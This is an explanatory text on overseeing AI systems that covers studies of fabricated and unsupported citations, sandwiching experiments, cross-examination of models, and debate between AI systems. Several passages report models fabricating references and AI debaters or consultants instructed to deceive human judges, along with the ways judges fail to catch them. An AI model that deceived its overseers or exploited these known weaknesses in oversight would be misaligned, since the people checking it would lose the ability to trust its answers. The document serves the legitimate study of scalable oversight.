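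Some professionals skip this comparison. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, physicians said they looked at which sources a system had used and felt reassured by them. A doctor who recognizes a respected journal in the list learns something about reliability but still doesn't know whether the article contains the claim.

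### Precision and recall

WebGPT, from Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), searched the web and attached references to its answers, which made the answers easier for people to grade. GopherCite, from Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), quoted its sources word for word, so readers had only a short passage to compare with the answer. Grading by hand is slow and hard to repeat, so later work used trained models for much of it. One example is ALCE, a benchmark by Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023). *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces the standard measures of citation quality to ALCE.

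Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the statement they are attached to. Suppose the lithium answer makes five statements and gives six citations:

| Statement | Citations | Citations that help | Full support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kidneys remove lithium from the body. | 1 | 1 | Yes |
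| Ibuprofen slows this down. | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Lithium becomes poisonous not far above treatment levels. | 2 | 2 (one gives the treatment level, the other the poisonous level) | Yes |
| Paracetamol leaves the removal of lithium unchanged. | 1 | 0 | No |
| Paracetamol is gentle on the stomach. | 0 | 0 | No |

Recall is 3 out of 5, or 60%, and precision is 4 out of 6, or 67%. If each citation had to support the whole statement by itself, precision would fall to 33%, because neither source on poisoning is enough alone. *MedCite* (2025), a system for answering medical questions with citations, uses a judge that distinguishes full, partial and no support. Two published precision scores are comparable only if they were calculated with the same rule for partial support.

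Recall matters more to the man because it measures how much of the answer he can confirm. Low precision mainly wastes his time, though a useless citation can also make an unsupported claim look supported. A system can raise precision by citing only its safest claims, so neither number is very informative without the other.

### References that do not exist

Language models can invent references as easily as they invent facts. For *GHOSTCITE* (2026), Xu, Qiu and colleagues asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 to list publications in 40 areas of computer science, then looked up each title in bibliographic databases and on the web. The share of invented references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's, with GPT-5 at 51%. Access to online search made no consistent difference. The test was harsh because each model had to fill a quota of 10 to 30 references. A system that cites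 a page it has just opened should do much better.

A more ordinary request produced fewer fabricated references but many with faulty details. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) turned 70 recommendations from orthopedic guidelines into questions and asked for references. Of the 2,736 references given by ChatGPT-5, which could search the web, 7% were graded as fabricated, 31% had the wrong title, and 49% had every bibliographic detail right. A single medical student graded each answer, and the "fabricated" group included studies missing from the PubMed database, so some may be real. A lay reader who searches for a wrong title may conclude that a real source does not exist, though the error does not make the medical claim false.

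Invented references have also entered the literature that readers would check claims against. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in four large collections of papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. A *Lancet* audit reported in Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) found only 4,046 fakes among 97.1 million references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The audits covered different collections, but a gap this wide probably also reflects different standards of proof for calling a reference fake.

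To establish that a source exists, an overseer therefore has to reach the source itself, not just find it in other papers' reference lists. Xu and colleagues found the same invalid reference in 16 different papers, and another that appeared only in Google Scholar's records of who had cited it.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

When a system works from web pages, most of its links work, and the problem becomes whether the linked pages support its claims. For *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models research 130 queries and write reports with links. Software opened the links, and a model then judged whether each page was on the right topic and supported the facts in the sentence that cited it.

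For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of citations were relevant. But the facts matched the cited page in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. The three open models produced a report with citations for at most 40% of queries.

Checking whether a citation is relevant is easier than checking whether it supports the claim, but it catches few unsupported claims. GPT-5.4's citations were relevant 94% of the time but supported the claim only 48% of the time. A reader who discarded the irrelevant citations would raise the supported share only to about 51%.

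The true rates of support are probably somewhat higher than the measured rates. A claim failed if the page contradicted or omitted it, or if the judge was uncertain. The software also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding uncited sentences, which may be more than the link was meant to cover.

Citations supported models' claims less often when the models searched longer. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits, that two models could make. With 2 calls, the facts matched the page in 79% of GPT-5.4's citations. With 10 calls the figure was 46%, and with 150 it was 17%. Claude Opus 4.6's figure fell from 80% to 58%. The average drop was 42 percentage points, while link validity and relevance stayed above 92%.

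Onweller and colleagues suspect information overload, in which a model drawing on many pages mixes up their contents. Longer searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Either way, the problem is worst in long reports, which the overseer is also least likely to check in full.

### What doctors found

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SourceCheckup, which splits a model's medical answer into statements and has GPT-4 compare each statement with every cited source. Three doctors judged 284 of these statement-source pairs. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time, while pairs of doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because a majority verdict is more stable than one doctor's. GPT-4 agreed with the individual doctors 81% to 88%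 of the time, so it was still about as good at this task as another doctor.

The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), covered seven models and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of the answers contained at least one statement that their sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

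The earlier version helps explain this figure. GPT-4 with web search also left about 30% of its statements unsupported, but it gave no sources at all in more than 20% of its answers. If those answers were about as long as the others, roughly 87% of the statements in the remaining answers had support. A lay reader can see that an answer has no sources, so a large part of the failure was the easiest kind to catch. The rest were real mismatches, since doctors reread 110 pairs that the checker had marked as unsupported and confirmed 105.

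These models are old, but newer systems still make such mistakes. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated nine research systems, most running models from 2026. On a 100-point scale for the quality of sources and their support for claims, ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86, Google's system 46 and Alibaba's 40. In a report on removing alcohol from wine, Google's system gave operating temperatures for a device called a spinning cone column but cited a study of a different technology. The study was real and on the right general subject, so a reader would have had to open it to find the error, but could have done so without knowing anything about winemaking.

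### Models as citation checkers

Few people will open every source in a long report. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, researchers spent 10 to 60 minutes per review evaluating and fact-checking AI answers to background questions. The obvious remedy is to have another model do the checking.

Using models to check whether references exist worked badly. Xu and colleagues gave the same 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and asked which were valid. With online search on, the models were right 38% of the time on average, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The invalid references came from published papers, so authors and reviewers had already missed them, and the models often accepted them while rejecting real ones.

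Ordinary software that looked up titles in databases did far better on the references the models had generated. A manual check found that all 400 sampled references it had accepted were real and 392 of the 400 it had flagged were invalid. Its flags were less reliable in published papers, where invalid references are rare. It flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and 16 research assistants took about a month to establish that 739 of those were invalid. Most of the others were real publications that were hard to find.

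Whether a source supports a claim is a matter of judgment, and automatic checkers give different results. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers. The checkers marked from about 3% to 18% of the citations as unsupported. On scientific claims that people had labeled, a small model called AttrScore accepted 90% of the supported claims and caught 54% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o accepted only 46% of the supported claims but caught 92% of the unsupported ones. The two were about equally good at ranking claims by how well they were supported, so they differed mostly in strictness.

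In the lithium example, a stricter checker would leave fewer errors in the accepted answers but reject more correct ones. Each of the answer's four facts had a 0.95 probability of being true, so a perfect check of the logic left 81% of accepted answers free of error. Suppose the cited pages support all the true facts and none of the false ones, and the man also rejects any answer in which the checker flags a fact. With AttrScore's error rates, 90% of the answers he accepts are free of error, and he accepts about two thirds of the answers whose facts are all true. With GPT-4o's error rates, 96% of the answers he accepts are free of error, but he accepts fewer than one in twenty of those whose facts are all true.

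Goo and colleagues offer a principled way to set the strictness. Take *n* citations that people have judged unsupported, have the checker score each for how likely the source is to support the claim, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share α of unsupported citations, set the threshold at the score in position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and flag every citation that scores at or below it. The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and α at 10%, *k* is 90. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions around the 99 known scores, so the checker flags it with a probability of at least 90%.

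This guarantee holds even for a poor checker, but a poor checker meets it by flagging many good citations as well. The guarantee also holds only if new errors resemble the labeled examples. If a system's mismatches become subtler, the guarantee no longer applies, and someone has to label new examples.

Checking sources may also fail to change the overall verdict on a report. In *CompareDR*, an automatic judge and a human reviewer independently compared pairs of reports. The judge matched the reviewer's overall preference in 69 of 80 pairs, whether or not it saw the results of source checks. They agreed on which report had the better evidence in 59% of pairs, the lowest agreement on any quality they compared. Because there was only one reviewer, it is hard to know who was wrong when they disagreed. The source checker also made mistakes, such as confusing publication years and marking reports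 down for sources it could not open.

### What a perfect check would miss

A conclusion can follow from several sources without appearing in any of them. For example, one page may state that the kidneys remove lithium and another that ibuprofen slows this removal, while neither states that ibuprofen raises lithium levels. SourceCheckup compares a statement with one source at a time, so it would mark this conclusion as unsupported. This may partly explain why GPT-4 with search gave fully supported answers to almost 80% of questions based on Mayo Clinic pages but only about 30% of those from a medical forum on Reddit, where the questions often required several sources. In such a case, the man can check the two facts against their pages and judge the inference himself.

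Selective citing is harder to deal with. Suppose ten trials have tested a supplement for knee pain. Three found a benefit and seven found none, but the system cites only the three. The answer is misleading even though every source exists and supports its sentence, so that citation precision and recall are both 100%. The user could ask for the best evidence against the answer, but he would be relying on the same system to supply it. A second system assigned to argue against the answer would be more likely to look for the omitted trials. In some debate experiments, both sides can show the judge quotations that software has verified.

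Some claims, such as a forecast, a new theorem or an explanation of one patient's unusual symptoms, are not in any source yet. Citations can support the background facts but cannot establish the new claim. In a proof, for example, a system may cite a real theorem whose conditions do not hold. The overseer then has to judge the reasoning, where his advantage is smaller if the system is more capable.

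### If models could check citations reliably

A reliable checker would help the overseer a good deal, because it could compare every statement in a long report with the full text of its sources. A system that guessed a fact would have to cite a real page that contained it, so most wrong guesses would fail the check. The overseer could treat any claim without a confirmed source as unknown, and would no longer have to trust the system's memory on matters that someone reliable had already written down.

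Developers would presumably also use such a checker in training, and models would learn to make claims that they can match to a page. This would reduce fabrication, but an unreliable page can still support a false claim. The remaining errors would tend to involve unreliable or selectively chosen sources, which lay readers are least able to detect. Models might also become overly cautious, because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a system could score perfectly on source support just by copying sentences from known sources.

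The man could limit the first problem by deciding in advance which publishers to trust. He might accept medical facts only from his country's medicines regulator and a few large hospitals. He can make that choice once, with advice from his doctor, instead of judging each source. The system would then be less able to choose convenient sources, but would also have to leave more of his questions unanswered.

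## Sandwiching experiments with a single system

When no reliable source covers a claim, an overseer can still question the system. The man who takes lithium could ask how ibuprofen affects the kidneys, rephrase the question in a new conversation, or ask for the strongest reason to doubt the answer. To find out how well this works, researchers need people who know less than the model and a way to check whether those people reached the right answer.

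### The design

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching experiments in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). In these experiments, a model's ability at some task lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts, who know less than the model, try to get it to do the task reliably. They may question, prompt or train it, but they may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have already written. The experts only score the result at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, people without clinical training would try to get GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to give only appropriate medical advice. They could not ask a clinician or consult the medical literature.

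*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a research procedure. The non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it does the task well, and the experts then check whether it does. If it does not, the researchers change the method and start again. They want a method that non-experts could apply correctly on the first attempt, because someone overseeing a system that outperforms every expert would have nobody to check the result.

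The design puts people in roughly the position of an overseer who knows less than the system but reasons more reliably, while experts can still detect their mistakes. A method that fails in these conditions is unlikely to work on a more capable system, but a success is harder to interpret. The experiment needs tasks that experts can score, which rules out questions on which a future system would know more than anyone. Such tasks also tend to have agreed answers, unlike many decisions in politics or ethics. A model that is merely unreliable may also be much easier to catch than one that is trying to mislead its overseer and has prepared for questions.

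### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran a simplified sandwiching experiment. Ten hired participants, five on each of two tasks, answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model. The first task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The researchers expected the model to know more about these subjects than the participants but to be poor at combining what it knew. The second task used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story, while the model had the whole text. The researchers scored responses against the official answers instead of using experts.

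| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with model, voting by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

With the model's help, participants beat the model's best result alone by about 10 points, and their own unaided scores by 18 and 28 points. Bowman and colleagues left one person in each group out of these figures because their unaided scores, 84% and 89%, meant they no longer counted as non-experts. They acknowledged that this made it harder to see cases where the model didn't help.

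The participants' notes describe a division of labor much like the one this kind of oversight depends on. On the exam questions, participants learned to trust the model's facts but distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions and specific facts before asking about the whole question, and posed each answer option as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation. On the stories, they asked the model for quotations and then looked for them in the text.

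They were also too sure of their answers. When the combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, the chosen answer was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. Participants sometimes accepted confident falsehoods that they could not check. Bowman and colleagues did not consider the method good enough for high-stakes use.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

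A person and a model can do better together than either does alone without evaluating each other's reasoning, if the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the others. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest that this explains part of the 2022 result. They reanalyzed the transcripts and found that on the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. Participants who went beyond one turn or reset the conversation were right less often. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model, where the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. A conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), adds that accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages.

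These are correlations, and long conversations may just be a sign of hard questions. Cross-examination could have helped a little on questions that people would otherwise have gotten wrong even more often. But simple arithmetic shows that the gain does not require it. Suppose a person answers a share *s* of the questions alone and is right on a share *r* of those, and accepts the model's answer to the rest. If the model's accuracy is *a* on both kinds of question, the pair's accuracy is

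*sr* + (1 − *s*)*a*,

which is *s*(*r* − *a*) more than the model achieves alone.

We can apply this to the exam questions by assuming that each person either knew an answer or guessed among the four options. Unaided accuracy of 57.2% then means they knew about 43% of the answers. If they accepted the answers of a model that is right 57.2% of the time on everything else, the pair would score 75.6%, close to the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues measured. The match is partly luck, because the calculation ignores that people misjudge what they know and that questions that are hard for a person are often hard for a model too.

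The gain shrinks as the model learns more, because it comes from questions that the person can answer and the model can't. With the same person and a model that is right 90% of the time, the gain would fall from 18 points to 4, and with a model that is right 98% of the time, to less than 1. If the person is right on only 90% of the questions they choose to answer, and the model would have been right on 95% of them, the pair does about 2 points worse than the model alone. In all these cases the person contributes extra facts, so a good score for the pair doesn't show whether the person could spot a flaw in the model's argument.

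This explanation doesn't work for the stories. Participants had not read them, so they had little knowledge of their own, and the length of the conversation made no difference to their accuracy. Yet they gained just as much over the model, probably because they had the text in front of them and could check the model's quotations against it, a form of citation verification.

### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

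Recchia and colleagues then designed an experiment in which people would have few facts to contribute. They recruited 192 participants online and gave each four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, the constructed language that also appears in *FindTheFlaws*. The model, GPT-3.5, answered three of each participant's four questions correctly and one incorrectly when asked directly. Participants first gave their own answer and then questioned the model, typically for about seven minutes per question and without internet access. The instructions included the tips from 2022, such as resetting the conversation and asking about specific facts.

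Alone, the participants were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. After questioning the model, they were right 71% of the time, so they had learned something from it. But they would have scored 75% by accepting all of its answers.

Each participant had one question that the model got wrong, making 192 in total, and participants ended with the right answer on 72 of them. The transcripts show that in 20 of those cases, the model had itself given the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 involved slips, outside help, prior knowledge or no useful information at all. In the remaining 40, participants had drawn out a contradiction or put the answer together from several replies. Questioning therefore exposed about one in five of the model's errors. However, an overall accuracy of 71% implies that participants also missed the right answer on about 100 of the 576 questions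 that the model had answered correctly, which is more than the 72 errors they corrected.

A contradiction shows that at least one of the model's replies is false, but not which one. In an experiment with two options, discrediting one is nearly enough to identify the right answer. But the man who takes lithium would learn only not to rely on what the system says about ibuprofen, although that could be enough to make him ask a pharmacist.

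Cross-examination also works much better on guesses than on errors the model makes consistently. If a model picks at random between two answers, its answers in five fresh conversations will contradict each other 94% of the time. If it has learned a falsehood from its training data, it may give the same wrong answer all five times, and the overseer would take its consistency as a good sign. For the same reason, Recchia and colleagues expect the technique to do little against a model that can deceive competently.

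They also tested whether any participant's technique was worth copying by having GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions, on which it normally scored 75%. The best participant's technique raised this to 85%, and no other came close. The successful conversations were unusually long and seem to have worked mainly by getting the model to reconsider. Many current models already reason at length before answering, so they would presumably gain less from such prompting.

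Before asking any questions, half of the participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the researchers found no reliable overall benefit from the arguments. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, which is clearly better than the participants without the arguments but not reliably different from those with them. When the model's own answer was wrong, participants who had read the arguments were right more often than those who had not, and the researchers saw no matching loss when it was right. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

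The arguments seem to have made people more skeptical in general. Those who had read both arguments moved less toward the model's answer, and a test found no clear effect on how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones. The model was right three times in four, so trusting it less also made their final probabilities somewhat less accurate.

### Researching an answer after seeing it

The participants in that experiment had little time and nothing to check the model against. For a second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and estimated the probabilities again. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes,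 without using AI, and gave a final judgment. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

Half of the participants also received guidance from GPT-4, consisting of six questions to research. For a Lojban sentence, for instance, one suggestion was to look up the exact meaning of the two verbs that distinguished the answers. The guidance did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. In the first of two waves, the guided group did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers changed the instructions and paid $15 for each correct answer.

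Poor guidance may be part of the reason. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, subject experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions, and even among those it had marked as high priority only 55%, would lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Asking any system how to check its own work has this problem, because whatever caused the original mistake may also affect its advice.

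Twenty minutes of research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, both right and wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, but it should have fallen on average. Suppose a wrong answer contains five true claims and one false one, and a right answer contains six true ones. Someone who is 75% sure of the answer checks one claim at random. If it is true, their confidence should rise slightly, to about 78%. If it is false, they should reject the answer. When the answer is wrong, they will find a true claim five times out of six, so their confidence should usually rise, but averaged over all wrong answers it should fall from 75% to 65%.

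Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports their existing beliefs. Participants' explanations support this. One participant who had come to trust a wrong answer wrote that they had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer." Another said they had no choice but to lean toward the AI's answer because it is usually right. But there were only 12 wrong answers, and the web pages on those subjects may have misled both the participants and the model.

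Another ten people answered the same questions using only the web. They averaged 73%, so research alone, GPT-4 alone and the two together all gave nearly the same accuracy. Two of the web-only group scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Because the group was small and not randomly assigned, the results cannot show that seeing the answer first held back people who were good at research. But they do suggest that overseers could take the simple precaution of doing their own research before looking at the system's answer.

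In both studies, open consultancy, in which the model chooses an answer and explains it, was hard to beat. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight protocol had outperformed open consultancy with a leading model. They point out that their own two attempts were simple.

### Trust without feedback

People might learn from experience how far to trust a system. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four discussions, the assistant was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed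 with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after every discussion, and others never did.

The table shows how many participants adopted the assistant's answer on the fifth question. In the first two rows, this was a question they had been unsure about, and the assistant argued for the correct answer about half the time. In the last two rows, it was the question they had been most confidently right about, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

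| Fifth question | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confidently right, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confidently right, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

People's trust in the assistant was high from the start and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. With feedback, they adjusted their trust, though even after four wrong answers in a row most still followed the assistant on a question they were unsure about. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference to their trust. In the second experiment, participants without feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as making more errors than the always-right one, but they followed its advice just as often.

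These results make one simplification in the 2022 experiment look more important. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every question, so they could learn when to distrust the model. Accuracy rose by less than a point from the first half of the experiment to the second, so the feedback may not have helped much, or participants may have learned what they needed from the first few questions. Either way, an overseer who has to rely on a system for facts will often get no such feedback, or get it too late.

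Jones and colleagues also measured whether true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, which many oversight protocols assume. In the first two experiments combined, participants first discussed a question they had been confident about, and accepted the assistant's answer 84% of the time when it was true and 57% when it was false. On the final question, which they had been unsure about, true answers had no advantage over false ones. So the conversations helped people judge the assistant's answers mainly when they already had firm views.

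In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to GPT-5 and others to a human advisor given the same instructions. Over all five discussions, GPT-5 persuaded participants 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time. On the last question, human advisors persuaded participants 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 did so 78% and 63% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps people argue badly for claims they don't understand or believe, and their listeners notice, while a model can defend either side fluently.

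This was a harsher test than most users will face. The experimenters told the assistants to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to make things up. The conversations were short, averaging 1.2 minutes in the first experiment, and participants had no procedure to follow beyond advice to think critically. A careful overseer with more time should do better, though in the studies by Recchia and colleagues, participants with more time and a procedure still did no better than they would have by deferring to the AI.

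### Letting the system ask the questions

The non-expert in these experiments has almost no information that the model needs. But when the task is to build something for the non-expert, the model needs to know what they want. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) adapted sandwiching to a case where someone with no background in software asks an AI system for a website. A short request leaves most decisions open, and the user would struggle to find faults in the finished code.

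The method breaks the request into a tree of small decisions and works through it before any code exists. At each branch, the system asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can reply that they don't know or don't care. The system records the preferences and revises the rest of the tree to fit them. At the end, it writes a requirements document, the detailed description that programmers work from.

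Zhou and colleagues had models write requirements documents for 37 real websites. These served as the users' hidden intentions, and the method's score was the share of the original requirements that the new document met. With GPT-5, the method scored 67%, compared with 50% for an ordinary conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 the scores were 62% and 57%, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro they were 55% and 36%. Zhou and colleagues emphasize the 54% improvement with Gemini, but it depends on an unusually weak comparison. Google's coding tool scored 46% with the same model and no conversation, and the improvement over that score is about 19%. The corresponding tool for Claude scored 60%, 2 points below the new method.

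The experiment involved very few people. A model simulated the users, and in a separate check, its answers matched those of human annotators 68% of the time, close to the 72% rate at which the annotators matched each other. Another model did most of the scoring. One hired non-expert tried the method on ten cases, and the more questions this person answered, the closer the documents came to the intended requirements.

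The approach is promising for the part of oversight where people say what they want. A restaurant owner can decide whether customers should be able to book without an account, and a system that asks about this in advance will probably build a better site than one that guesses. But if the system also says that it stores customers' card details safely, the owner has to take that on trust, just as the man who takes lithium has to trust what he is told about ibuprofen.

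## Debate when the judge lacks the facts

An overseer who questions a single AI system hears only what that system presents. Debate adds a second system that knows as much as the first and argues against it, and the overseer judges between them. Courts do something similar when each side calls its own expert witness. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose answers people cannot check unaided.

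### The protocol and its central claim

A debate has five parts:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who made the most useful true statements.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each debater learns to beat the other.

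Suppose the man who takes lithium judges a debate about painkillers. The first system recommends ibuprofen because it works better on a swollen joint. The second recommends paracetamol and replies that ibuprofen slows the body's removal of lithium, quoting a medicines regulator. The first must answer that point or lose, however good its other points are. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument to its end, while a full comparison of the two drugs might cover dozens.

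Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this holds, both debaters do best by being honest, because every false statement gives the opponent something to refute. They treat the claim as an empirical question, and the answer may differ between subjects and judges. One of their worries is that a judge who already believes a falsehood may reject even a sound refutation of it.

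A counting problem shows how a short exchange can settle a long question. There are 168 prime numbers up to 1,000. Suppose one debater claims there are 170, and the other objects. The first must then say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts is also wrong, so the objector picks that half and the first debater has to split it again. After ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Twenty splits would be enough for a range of a million.

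The judge in this example can check the last step without help. A judge who lacks the facts needs something else to check, such as evidence that neither debater can fake. Irving and colleagues point out that people can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

In one small experiment, two programs debated which digit a handwritten image showed, taking turns revealing pixels to a judge program that saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar chose the six pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest debater won 89% of the time. Part of that gain came from the judge having only two digits to choose between. When the judge considered all ten digits and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong one, the honest debater won 74% of the time.

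### What an unanswered claim tells the judge

Irving and colleagues also describe a game for people, in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Each debater can say anything but may reveal only one pixel. If one debater falsely claims that a certain pixel is green, the other can win by revealing it. If the other leaves the pixel hidden, the judge can treat the claim as true without seeing it.

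A short calculation shows when this inference is safe. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true before the opponent replies. Let *d* be the chance that the opponent convincingly refutes the claim if it is false, and *w* the chance that the opponent seems to refute it even though it is true. If the opponent leaves the claim standing, the probability that it is true becomes

*p*(1 − *w*) / (*p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

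Suppose the judge initially thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and the opponent refutes 80% of false claims but also seems to refute 10% of true ones. A claim the opponent doesn't refute is then 82% likely to be true. If the opponent refutes 95% of false claims, that probability rises to 95%. If the opponent seems to refute true and false claims at the same rate, it stays at 50%.

The judge doesn't need to know the subject to reason this way, but does need a reason to think that *d* is well above *w*. An opponent with the same knowledge as the speaker raises *d*, because it can recognize a false claim. Evidence that nobody can fake lowers *w*. If one system tells the man that ibuprofen is safe with lithium and the other says it isn't, he can't choose between them on their word alone, but he has a reason to believe the second if it can show him a regulator's page.

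Shared errors lower *d*. Two copies of one model have equal knowledge, but if both have wrongly learned that ibuprofen is safe to take with lithium, neither will object to that claim, and their silence will mislead the judge.

### Human debates about hidden stories

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first positive result for debate on a realistic task. The experiment is dated, since its AI debater was GPT-4, but the paper describes in unusual detail how judges go wrong.

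The study used hard questions from QuALITY, the collection of story questions also used in the 2022 sandwiching experiment. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and the researchers randomly assigned one debater to argue for each answer. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The judge saw genuine quotations highlighted in yellow, and so knew that the words came from the story but could not see their context. After each round, the judge could comment, ask questions, and either continue or end the debate.

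The comparison condition was consultancy, in which one informed party argues to the judge for a single answer. The consultant was randomly assigned to defend either the right answer or the wrong one. This is harder for the judge than open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend and may be right most of the time.

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and six belonged to the research team. A judge's score was

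log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Someone who said 50% and left at once would score −1.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge right | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
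| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

In these 413 sessions, judges did clearly better with debate than with consultancy when the arguers were human, though the difference was barely statistically significant. When the arguers were AIs, judges did about equally well with both. Judges scored better on average than if they had always answered 50% only in human debates, partly because the scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

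Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 deceived its judges much less often. They were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one, perhaps because its lies were easy to spot and judges stayed somewhat suspicious even when it was honest. It was also a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the humans did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

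Human consultants quoted slightly more new text per round than human debaters, and by the end they had shown the judge 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates. Judges still did worse with consultants than with debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant has to prove everything, while a debater can rely on points that the opponent has failed to refute. The calculation above would predict this.

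### Why skill might help debate and hurt consultancy

Michael and colleagues examined the roughly 25 mistakes that judges made in each of the two human conditions and noted the causes, sometimes several per mistake. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage. A more skilled consultant would presumably hide the passage better, but in a debate the opponent can quote it.

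In 46% of the debate mistakes, the honest debater failed to present important evidence, which a more skilled debater would be more likely to present. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In a third, the judge ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before anyone could reply. Requiring one more round in those cases would be an easy fix.

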